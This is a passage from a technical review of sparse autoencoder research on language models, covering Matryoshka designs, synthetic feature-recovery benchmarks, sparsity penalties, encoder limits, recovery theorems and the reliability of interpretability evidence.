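The Matryoshka design reduced absorption on language models. In Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, larger autoencoders had worse absorption scores in every earlier design tested, while Matryoshka autoencoders generally kept or improved their performance.

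However, the smallest dictionary is itself a narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging. As Chanin and colleagues showed in *Feature Hedging*, its "animal" latent would tend to include a little of each common animal. Hedging adds some of "dog" to the encoder of the general latent, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiplied the smaller dictionary's loss by an adjustable weight. In a toy example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 almost exactly balanced the two effects.

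Balancing the two effects was harder on Gemma-2-2B. Reducing the weight by about a quarter at each step down in dictionary size improved several scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka autoencoders. One score was better with heavier weights, though, and the researchers showed that a single weight cannot always cancel both effects for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

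### Features with more than one direction

All of these experiments still gave each feature one direction and a varying strength. Engels and colleagues found apparent exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle, as do the months of the year. Describing a position on a circle takes two dimensions, so a strength along one direction is not enough. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes a certain number of days after another. A sparse autoencoder could still reconstruct the circle with a separate latent for each day, but the list of latents would not show that Sunday leads back to Monday. The shape is in dispute, as the title of *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) suggests. That paper examines where Llama-3.1-8B places sentences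 that give two possible days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

### Recovery from more realistic synthetic data

The toy experiments with correlation and hierarchy had only a few features. In 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a much larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active on each input. The most common is active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. The features also vary in strength.

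About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees with four levels. In each tree, a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. For example, a "dog" feature and a "bird" feature would both require "animal" and would exclude each other. A child feature is also stronger when its parent is stronger.

*SynthSAEBench* also corrects Conjecture's method of correlating features, which left them almost independent. For every vector, it draws a set of correlated random numbers and activates the features whose numbers exceed a threshold, so linked features occur together more often. With the standard settings, however, two of these numbers typically have a correlation of only about 0.05, so most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy.

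Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than features. They measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which resembles MMCS but matches each latent with a different feature, so duplicate latents cannot all count as successes. They also use the F1 score to measure how well each latent detects its closest feature.

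None of the five designs tested came close to perfect detection. The best, a Matryoshka autoencoder, had an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The highest MCC was 0.78, according to *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a later post by Chanin.

A second large test from 2026, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. It had much stronger interference and gave each feature its own latent. The second-to-last row of the table below estimates the typical false signal in a readout as a fraction of the typical strength of an active feature.

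| | Conjecture | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 2 | 32 | 21 |
| Active features per input | 5 | 20 | 34 |
| Latents per feature | 1 to 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Typical false signal | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Best recovery | Nearly complete | Nearly complete in the easier version, only the most common features in the harder one | MCC of 0.78 |

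In the easier version of the *Sanity Checks* data, an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of its strongest latents on each input recovered nearly all the features. Three other designs, including a Matryoshka autoencoder, recovered almost none of them, although they reconstructed about 70% of the variance. In the version with variable frequencies, every design recovered only the most common features.

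Conjecture's features also varied in frequency, and its autoencoder recovered nearly all of them, so unequal frequencies alone do not explain the failure. Interference is a likelier cause. The compressed sensing limit described earlier requires the number of dimensions to be at least proportional to k log(n/k), where k of the n features are active. Using natural logarithms, k log(n/k) is about 23 for Conjecture's data, which had 256 dimensions, and about 102 for the *Sanity Checks* data, which had 100. If the unknown constant of proportionality is near 1, the *Sanity Checks* data was at the limit of what any method could decode.

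Much of the lower recovery on *SynthSAEBench* comes instead from the small dictionary. Chanin tested this by training only a decoder with 4,096 columns and giving it the true feature strengths, which ruled out encoder mistakes. The MCC was still only about 0.87. By this estimate, the size of the dictionary and the squared error account for more than half of the gap between 0.78 and a perfect score.

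An autoencoder of that size can get a perfect score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an artificial one with the true directions of the first 4,096 features, which scores 1 by construction. But training for low squared error leads to hedging on a larger scale, because a latent reduces the error by also representing part of a feature that has no latent of its own.

Because their data satisfy the assumption that features are directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training. The results show that this assumption is not enough for good recovery, but not that it holds in language models or that violations of it do little harm there. The benchmark still gives every feature one exact direction, chosen at random and then moved slightly away from its neighbours, and adds no noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also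 had to guess how many features a real model has and how strongly they depend on each other.

The score can be improved considerably. Chanin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments on the benchmark with occasional guidance. The resulting autoencoder matched the probes' F1 score of 0.97, but its MCC rose only to 0.84. Its latents were active on nearly the right inputs, but many of their directions were still noticeably wrong. Chanin suspected that some of the gain came from tuning to this particular dataset. One of the main changes, an extra step that refines the encoder's first estimate, seemed to fail on language models at the setting that worked best on the synthetic data.

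## What the experiments assumed about the autoencoder

The success on synthetic activations also encouraged three beliefs about the method, all of which later work has qualified: that an L1 penalty is the right way to measure sparsity, that the autoencoder will recover the features across a wide range of penalty strengths, and that one linear layer followed by a ReLU is a good enough encoder.

### Shrinkage from the L1 penalty

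In his later review of the December 2022 report from Conjecture, Sharkey wrote that the L1 penalty probably makes autoencoders systematically underestimate how strongly features are active. A reader who had thought L1 penalties were exactly right for sparse reconstruction replied with an example that had changed their mind. Suppose an autoencoder with a single latent has to reconstruct the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess x:

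(2 − x)² + x

The loss, (2 − x)² + x, is 2 at the correct guess, x = 2. It is lower at x = 1.5, where the derivative, −2(2 − x) + 1, is zero and the loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. The squared error is almost flat near the correct answer, so a slightly smaller guess adds little error, while the penalty falls in proportion to the guess. For a feature of strength a and a penalty weight α, the guess that minimizes the loss is a − α/2, or zero if a is below α/2.

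Tibshirani described this shrinkage in 1996 as a general property of L1 penalties, as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) note in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Conjecture's main test could not have detected the shrinkage, because MMCS does not measure how strongly latents activate.

The L1 penalty stands in for L0, the number of active latents. If the penalty in the example were 1 for any guess above zero, the best guess would be exactly 2, since a smaller positive guess would have the same penalty. But a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

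### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a latent's bias affects both whether the latent activates and how strongly. With a bias of −0.5, a false signal of 0.3 correctly produces no activation, but a real signal of 2 comes out as 1.5. Three designs that researchers introduced or scaled up in 2024 avoid this.

Gated autoencoders calculate which latents are active separately from how strong they are, which limits the side effects of the L1 penalty. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty. They keep the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero, so nothing shrinks the remaining values. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

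JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a threshold, set signals below it to zero, and leave signals above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a signal of 0.3 gives 0 and a signal of 2 gives 2. Because the output jumps at the threshold, the ordinary gradient cannot be used to adjust the threshold, so training uses an artificial gradient for signals close to it.

The sparsity penalty can also change. In the version that Anthropic developed, and that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used in *Sparse but Wrong*, an activation a adds tanh(ca) to the penalty when the decoder direction has length 1. This function rises quickly and levels off at 1, so the penalty behaves much like a count of active latents. With c = 4, reducing an activation from 2 to 1.5 lowers the penalty by about 0.00001, compared with 0.5 under an L1 penalty.

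These designs usually reconstruct activations better than L1 autoencoders with the same number of active latents, but they are not better in every respect. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) rated TopK above L1 on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but below it on consistency, because TopK's features depended more on the random starting weights. They were promoting their own method, which they rated best on both. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation by Minegishi and colleagues, based on words with several meanings, in which plain ReLU autoencoders remained competitive with TopK and JumpReLU.

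Removing the L1 penalty also leaves open how many latents should be active. With a TopK autoencoder, someone has to choose that number, k.

### The right number of active latents

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for several designs and prefer the design with the lowest curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that latents mix features when L0 is set incorrectly.

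Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the others, and there are no other correlations. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct dictionary but moved away from it, as the latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of the first. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents took on a negative component instead, and without correlations the latents didn't mix features.

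The squared error causes this, much as it causes feature hedging, except that the autoencoder is short of activations rather than latents. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 15% of inputs and together on 10%, and only one latent may activate at a time. With correct latents, every input that contains both features leaves one of them out, for an average error of 0.10. Now tilt the first latent by θ towards the second feature and use it whenever both are active. The average error becomes

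0.15 sin²θ + 0.10(1 − sin 2θ)

which reaches its minimum of 0.05 at about 27 degrees. The dictionary has a latent for each feature, but the wrong directions halve the error. In this extreme case, tilting would reduce the error even if the features were independent, whereas the five-feature runs showed mixing only with correlations.

A larger experiment had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoder recovered every feature when its own L0 was 11, but not when it was 5 or 18. Many latents were still correct at 18, but all of them were affected at 5. With L0 limited to 5, the faulty dictionary had a lower squared error (2.73) than the true features (4.88). This is a reason to be cautious about the reconstruction error comparisons that made TopK and JumpReLU popular.

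Training also recovered better from starting with too high an L0 than from starting with too low an L0. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

### Why the 2022 range looked so wide

Conjecture found good recovery across a tenfold range of L1 coefficients. This may be compatible with the experiment in which reducing L0 from 2 to 1.8 does damage, because the tenfold change in the coefficient may have changed L0 by only about 7%. That rough estimate comes from the earlier calculation for a single feature. In Conjecture's set-up, a correct latent stays inactive when its feature's strength is below α/4, where α is the L1 coefficient. Strengths were uniform between 0 and 1, so the latent misses a fraction α/4 of the feature's occurrences. Of the five features active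 on a typical input, about 4.96 would be detected at α = 0.03 and about 4.6 at α = 0.3. The estimate ignores interference.

The JumpReLU runs in *Sparse but Wrong* fit this explanation, since L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. Conjecture's "loss stickiness" may have been the same effect.

The features in the 2022 experiment were also almost independent, so an autoencoder with a somewhat low L0 would have had few correlations to exploit. The experiment showed that the L1 coefficient need not be exact, but it therefore could not show how much harm a wrong L0 does when features are strongly correlated.

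### L0 in language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for evidence of mixing in the dictionary. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions should overlap more. The researchers measured this overlap by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. In the toy experiments, this average was lowest at the true L0. The minimum was still roughly at the true L0 when they represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, which forced the features themselves to overlap.

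They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The average similarity rose sharply for both models as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that could use only a few latents also performed best at an L0 of about 200, across more than 100 tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which by this evidence is too low.

The main evidence for this conclusion is that the two measures agree, since neither identifies the true features. The classification tasks cover only properties that people have labelled. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend using the curve to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low rather than to find an exact optimum. They tested only a few layers.

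A language model may not have a single correct L0. In another toy run, with 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common, so the right value depends on the size of the dictionary. In an autoencoder with an L0 of 750 in a middle layer of Gemma, some latents seemed to activate too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU can adjust for this because each latent has its own threshold, which may be why it did much better than BatchTopK on the classification tasks at high L0.

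### The limits of a one-step encoder

An autoencoder with the right dictionary and the right sparsity must still identify which features are active in each input. Its encoder does this in a single pass, using the same learned function for every input. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse code for the same dictionary.

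The three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why the gap exists. Their unit direction vectors, g₁, g₂ and g₃, sum to zero. Suppose at most two features are active at once. If the first two both have strength 1, the activation vector is g₁ + g₂, which equals −g₃. With non-negative strengths, the sparsest way to build this vector is the correct one, (1, 1, 0). An encoder that takes the dot product of this vector with each feature's direction gets 1 − ½ = ½ for each of the first two features and −1 for the third, so after the ReLU it returns (½, ½, 0). It finds the right features but halves their strengths, even without an L1 penalty.

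Other encoder weights do not solve the problem. Let w be the weights of the first latent. For this latent to return the right strength whenever the first feature is active, alone or with either of the others, w · g₁ must be 1 and both w · g₂ and w · g₃ must be 0. But g₁ = −g₂ − g₃, so w · g₁ must also be 0, a contradiction. Adding a bias does not help.

O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that no encoder made of one linear layer and a ReLU can exactly recover every sparse combination of features if the features outnumber the dimensions and two or more can be active together. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees that a solution exists. Before the ReLU, the encoder's outputs have only as many independent directions as the input has dimensions, but exact recovery would require one for each feature.

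This is a worst-case result. Earlier theorems show that similar encoders can be right with high probability on randomly chosen combinations, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that the two results do not conflict. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much accuracy an encoder loses in practice.

### Comparing the encoder with stronger ones

O'Neill and colleagues used synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three features active at a time. They compared the ordinary encoder with three alternatives. The first was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one extra hidden layer, and the second was iterative sparse coding. The third learned its dictionary with an ordinary autoencoder, then optimised the coefficients separately for each input. They scored both coefficients and dictionaries with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

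| What the method received | Result |
|---|---|
| The true coefficients, as training targets | The best MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the ordinary encoder |
| The true dictionary | MLPs scored nearly 10% higher, and optimising each input scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding estimated the coefficients more than 10% better than the other methods; MLPs and sparse coding both learned dictionaries about 10% better than the ordinary autoencoder's |

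The middle row measures the gap most directly, since all the methods had the correct directions. The advantage of MLPs over the ordinary encoder grew slightly in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

These conditions were much harder than Conjecture's. By the estimate used earlier, the typical false signal was 0.61 of an active feature's typical strength in the small test and 0.32 in the large one, compared with 0.14 in 2022. The methods also had only 1,024 training vectors in the test where they received neither the coefficients nor the dictionary. Strengths came from a normal distribution, so about half would have been negative. This would put an encoder that ends in a ReLU at a disadvantage against sparse coding. A simple encoder was probably adequate for the 2022 data, where interference was weak, but that success does not carry over to denser data.

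O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on one layer of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. In automated scoring, the median F1 score was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and sparse coding. Oddly, sparse coding did no better than the ordinary autoencoder, though it had been the best method on synthetic data when nothing was known. The researchers attributed this to its training, which fits with its reconstruction error being the highest of the three.

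The result also bears on Anthropic's choice of a weak encoder, made because a stronger one might find properties the language model cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues consider this limit on the encoder too restrictive, because a layer's activations result from many earlier rounds of computation. But the next layer might still be unable to access information that took many steps to produce. High interpretability scores do not resolve this question, because they do not measure whether the model uses a latent.

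A stronger encoder may not close the gap completely either. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training finds the optimal codes.

### When recovery is provable

Some theorems about autoencoders recovering planted features predate the 2022 experiment. According to O'Neill and colleagues, many of these theorems assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary, but Conjecture's autoencoder started from directions unrelated to the planted features. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 set other conditions, which the 2022 experiment generally did not meet.

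Cui and colleagues proved that the best possible autoencoder recovers all the features if it has at least one latent per feature, no two feature directions have a positive overlap, and features become so rare that practically no input contains more than one. The autoencoder in their proof has no bias or L1 penalty, and its encoder and decoder share one matrix. In Conjecture's data, about half of all pairs of random directions overlapped positively. Features were inactive about 99% of the time on average, but because there were 512 of them, only about 4% of inputs had fewer than two active.

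Cui and colleagues showed that recovered strengths can shrink or vanish when more features are active, even without an L1 penalty. In one example, two features point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and the autoencoder returns 0.2 and 0. No encoder could do better, because the activation vector contains only the difference between the two strengths. This error comes from superposition, unlike the amortisation gap, which a better encoder would close.

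Chen and colleagues proved that features can be recovered when each input has several active ones. Their training method replaces the L1 penalty with a negative bias that controls how often each latent activates. The proof covers a simplified version with a fixed bias, in which each latent learns independently of the others. The proof's main conditions for n features compare with the 2022 experiment as follows.

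| Condition | Conjecture's experiment |
|---|---|
| The number of active features per input stays below a fixed limit | Roughly met, with about 5 |
| Feature directions are random and nearly perpendicular | Met, with a typical cosine of 0.06 |
| When one feature is active, any other is active far less than 1/√n of the time, or 4.4% for 512 features | Not met, if the most common feature was active on about 5% of inputs |
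| Features are about equally common | Not met, if the rarest was about 170 times rarer than the most common |
| The autoencoder is very wide, with about n³ latents when three equally strong features are active | Not met, with 512 latents instead of more than 100 million |

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so Conjecture's success does not contradict it. The width requirement is the least realistic condition. About three latents per feature were enough in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, where latents could influence one another during training. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, so other latents are less likely to learn it.

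The limit on how often features can occur together matters more. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the rate of co-occurrence approached 1/√n, where n is the number of features. For a language model with a million features, the limit would be 0.1%. Any hierarchy among features breaks this limit completely, since "animal" is active every time "dog" is.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) asked the more modest question of when two training runs will agree. Two runs that disagree cannot both have found the true features. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input. Conjecture's agreement test compared only dictionaries, so it would have missed this difference.

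Their positive result requires accurate reconstruction, dense sampling of the data, nearly perpendicular directions for features active on the same inputs, and enough variety in how features combine. Conjecture's planted features plausibly met the last two conditions, since their directions were random and they occurred almost independently. The condition on combinations requires that some pairs of inputs share one feature and no other. A strict hierarchy fails it because, for example, any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal".

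## What the experiments assumed about evidence from real models

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers had to rely on indirect signs of success. Conjecture looked for agreement between dictionaries, assuming that only one dictionary is right. The teams that followed it also looked for latents that a person or a language model could explain. Since 2025, several groups have tested how far these signs can be trusted.

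### Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

The cleanest agreement test compares two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). On one MLP of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, they shared 42%. The overlap was incomplete in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs.

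Conjecture's premise assumes that a dictionary has room for every feature, and it implies that at least one dictionary in each pair is mostly wrong. Without that room, two dictionaries could overlap little even if every latent in both were real. Suppose a layer has N features and each autoencoder perfectly learns a random J of them. The expected overlap is then J/N, so an overlap of 30% between dictionaries of 131,000 latents would fit a layer with about 437,000 features.

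Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more than larger ones, as Huben had in 2023. The opposite would be true if each dictionary learned a random selection of features. Autoencoders probably learn the most common features reliably and differ in how they use the remaining latents. Those latents might represent rare features, noise, or one of several equally good ways to divide up the same information, and the overlap alone cannot distinguish these cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

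ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty learned more of the same features across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same level of sparsity. Some of the disagreement between seeds therefore comes from the newer designs that replaced the L1 penalty. Gated autoencoders and longer training also increased the overlap.

A latent that reappears with every seed is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, but it could still be a product of the loss function rather than match a real feature. Principal component analysis, for example, usually returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, whether or not they match any features.

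### Latents that larger dictionaries add or combine

Dictionaries of different sizes disagree for other reasons. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examined whether any dictionary size yields a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be divided further. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would approach such a set.

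The team tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by moving latents into it from a larger one, a method they called stitching. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error falls if a latent adds missing information and rises if the dictionary already represents that information. For example, if two latents with the same direction both respond at strength 1 to a feature of strength 1, the reconstruction has strength 2 and the squared error is 1 instead of 0.

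The main experiments used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in the smallest. Adding these latents to the smallest dictionary tended to lower its error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs. The difference was about half as large for the dictionary that contained the latent.

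A dictionary with one latent per dimension can be expected to miss something. New latents also appeared at each doubling of dictionary size up to 12,288, so larger dictionaries do more than split existing features. Conjecture's agreement test ignored such extra latents.

The remaining 879 latents had a close match, and some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. This suggested that larger dictionaries also combine features, as the argument about red triangles predicts. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each original direction.

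A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether the parts were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini explanations of a latent's parts and asked it to pick out that latent from five. It was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

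This is good evidence that the directions share structure, but weaker evidence that the Einstein latent is just a combination. A second autoencoder could summarise a cluster of related latents, like those Bricken and colleagues had found, even if the model represented Einstein as a single unit. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found left out much of what makes each latent distinct.

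The parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents. Replacing them with the nearest latents from that dictionary and retraining the encoder reduced accuracy only slightly, so the parts do not seem to be a quirk of the second autoencoder. The same information can therefore be described at more than one level, and reconstruction does not show which level the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommended trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and were unsure whether canonical units exist.

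### Interpretable latents from untrained networks

In 2022, a reader proposed checking for false positives on data with few features. The same reader also suggested using the language model's first layer as a baseline, because it should have fewer features than later layers.

Heap and colleagues took this kind of test further by training autoencoders on untrained or randomised transformers. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to several variants. One was the model before training. Another had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest.

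They also ran a control in which explanations should fail. They kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the word "cat" had a different vector each time it appeared.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents. It was then given an explanation and passages with marked tokens, and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random networks did relatively poorly in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

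The latents still differed in a way the scores did not capture. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

is 0 if the latent responds only to "file" and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight different tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Their latents mostly responded to one token or a few, which makes them easy to explain.

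Whether these latents are false positives depends on what they are taken to show. A random network still gives each token its own fixed vector, and each position in a text holds only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens, so the network's input is a sparse combination of directions. An autoencoder that recovers the direction for "file" has found a real property of the input that the network represents, but not something the network learned. Heap and colleagues similarly suggested that random networks may preserve or even amplify sparse structure in their input, and that autoencoders may describe this simple computation faithfully.

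The team narrowed its claims in revision. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later version limits the similarity to "many settings" and treats the usual scores as useful but insufficient. It also mentions two contrary results, including a 2024 study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

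Anthropic's one-layer study is the other contrary result. Heap and colleagues cite it as a case where automated scores separated trained from random networks. That is only partly right, because the shuffled model had higher scores for predicting activations until the team excluded single-token latents. Both studies therefore point to the same weakness in the scores, and in both, differences appeared when the researchers looked beyond the average.

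### Dictionaries that are partly random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, tests whether the autoencoder has to learn anything, whereas a random transformer tests whether the network does. The researchers kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder in one of three ways: they froze the decoder directions at random values, froze the encoder at random values, or required the decoder directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The rest of the autoencoder trained as usual.

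One autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, after only 5% of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved. Perhaps autoencoders reconstruct well by making small adjustments to random directions instead of finding features.

The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token. Probing measures how well a classifier can identify a concept, such as the language of a text, from the one or five latents most relevant to it. Causal editing measures whether replacing some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model change one fact, such as the country, while leaving others alone.

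| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretability tests, the dictionary whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. In these tests, GPT-4o-mini used an explanation of a latent to judge which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.50. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

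The number of latents explains part of this. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. By the chance formula given earlier, the best of that many random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with any given concept, five times the typical value. A test that first selects the most relevant latent therefore gives a higher result partly by chance.

The baselines are less random than they sound, however. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to detect real features. When the decoder can move slightly, it can learn something too. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of the restricted directions. That rules out a close match, but not a partial one. Let u be a latent's random starting direction and g a feature at right angles to it. The latent may move to

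v = 0.8u + 0.6g

which satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, when chance would give about 0.02. A tighter limit of 0.95 still allows 0.31. The good scores of this baseline may therefore come partly from learned features mixed with random directions.

No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every test. The frozen decoder came closest on probing with one latent but did poorly on editing. Its random directions followed the overall spread of the real activations, so they contained some information about the data.

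The editing scores are harder to interpret than they look in the table because each one averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B explained no variance and scored at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all the dictionaries, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores show that the edits in that layer barely worked, so their similarity isn't evidence that random dictionaries edit well.

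Korznikov and colleagues made 60 statistical comparisons on single-latent probing and editing, across three layers in two language models. The trained autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of them. The other 19 are weak evidence of equality because each variant had only three training runs. The study shows that a respectable score on these tests is not enough evidence that the features are real, but it does not show that training adds nothing.

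Measuring agreement between dictionaries would identify some of these baselines. Two dictionaries with separately frozen random decoders would have an MMCS of about 0.10, no better than chance, even if their latents did well on probing. Researchers can therefore learn more from agreement and interpretability together than from either alone.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs from their own synthetic tests on *SynthSAEBench*. With 100 active latents, TopK reached an MMCS of 0.83 and the Matryoshka autoencoder only 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found the Matryoshka design best at detecting features on the same benchmark. The two teams used different measures, but the reversal suggests that training settings caused some of the poor recovery.

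TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where restricted TopK dictionaries again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. According to the abstract, current autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised paper concludes more mildly that the findings are a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The paper recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them on each test separately.

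### Separable directions and the units a network uses

A dictionary could pass all these tests and still divide activations differently from the network. In his later review of Conjecture's report, Sharkey wrote that sparse autoencoders find separable directions, which need not match the network's "ontology", the distinctions the network makes. He thought the learned features were probably too fine-grained and not the most relevant to how the network functions.

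A sparse autoencoder can learn separate latents for directions that the rest of the model does not distinguish. Suppose an activation vector is a₁g₁ + a₂g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular directions that are seldom active together, and every later layer responds only to the sum a₁ + a₂. An autoencoder will probably still learn two latents, because the data contain two separate directions. The loss depends only on the activations, so replacing all the later layers would leave the dictionary unchanged.

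Synthetic activations could not have revealed this problem, because no network used them. The task was only to recover features planted as components of the data. In a language model, researchers also want to know which components the model computes with. Cunningham and colleagues proposed training autoencoders to preserve the model's output, which would at least make the loss depend on the later layers.

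Sharkey also pointed out that a dictionary doesn't summarise how its features interact. Even with a correct list of features for each layer, researchers would still have to work out how the features in one layer produce those in the next.

### Performance on practical tasks

If researchers cannot verify the features directly, they can test whether the dictionary helps with a task that has a measurable result. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on such tasks, including probing, and said it would give research on them lower priority, even though Google DeepMind had produced Gemma Scope. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, which changes a model's output by altering its activations, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence that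 other methods often do better.

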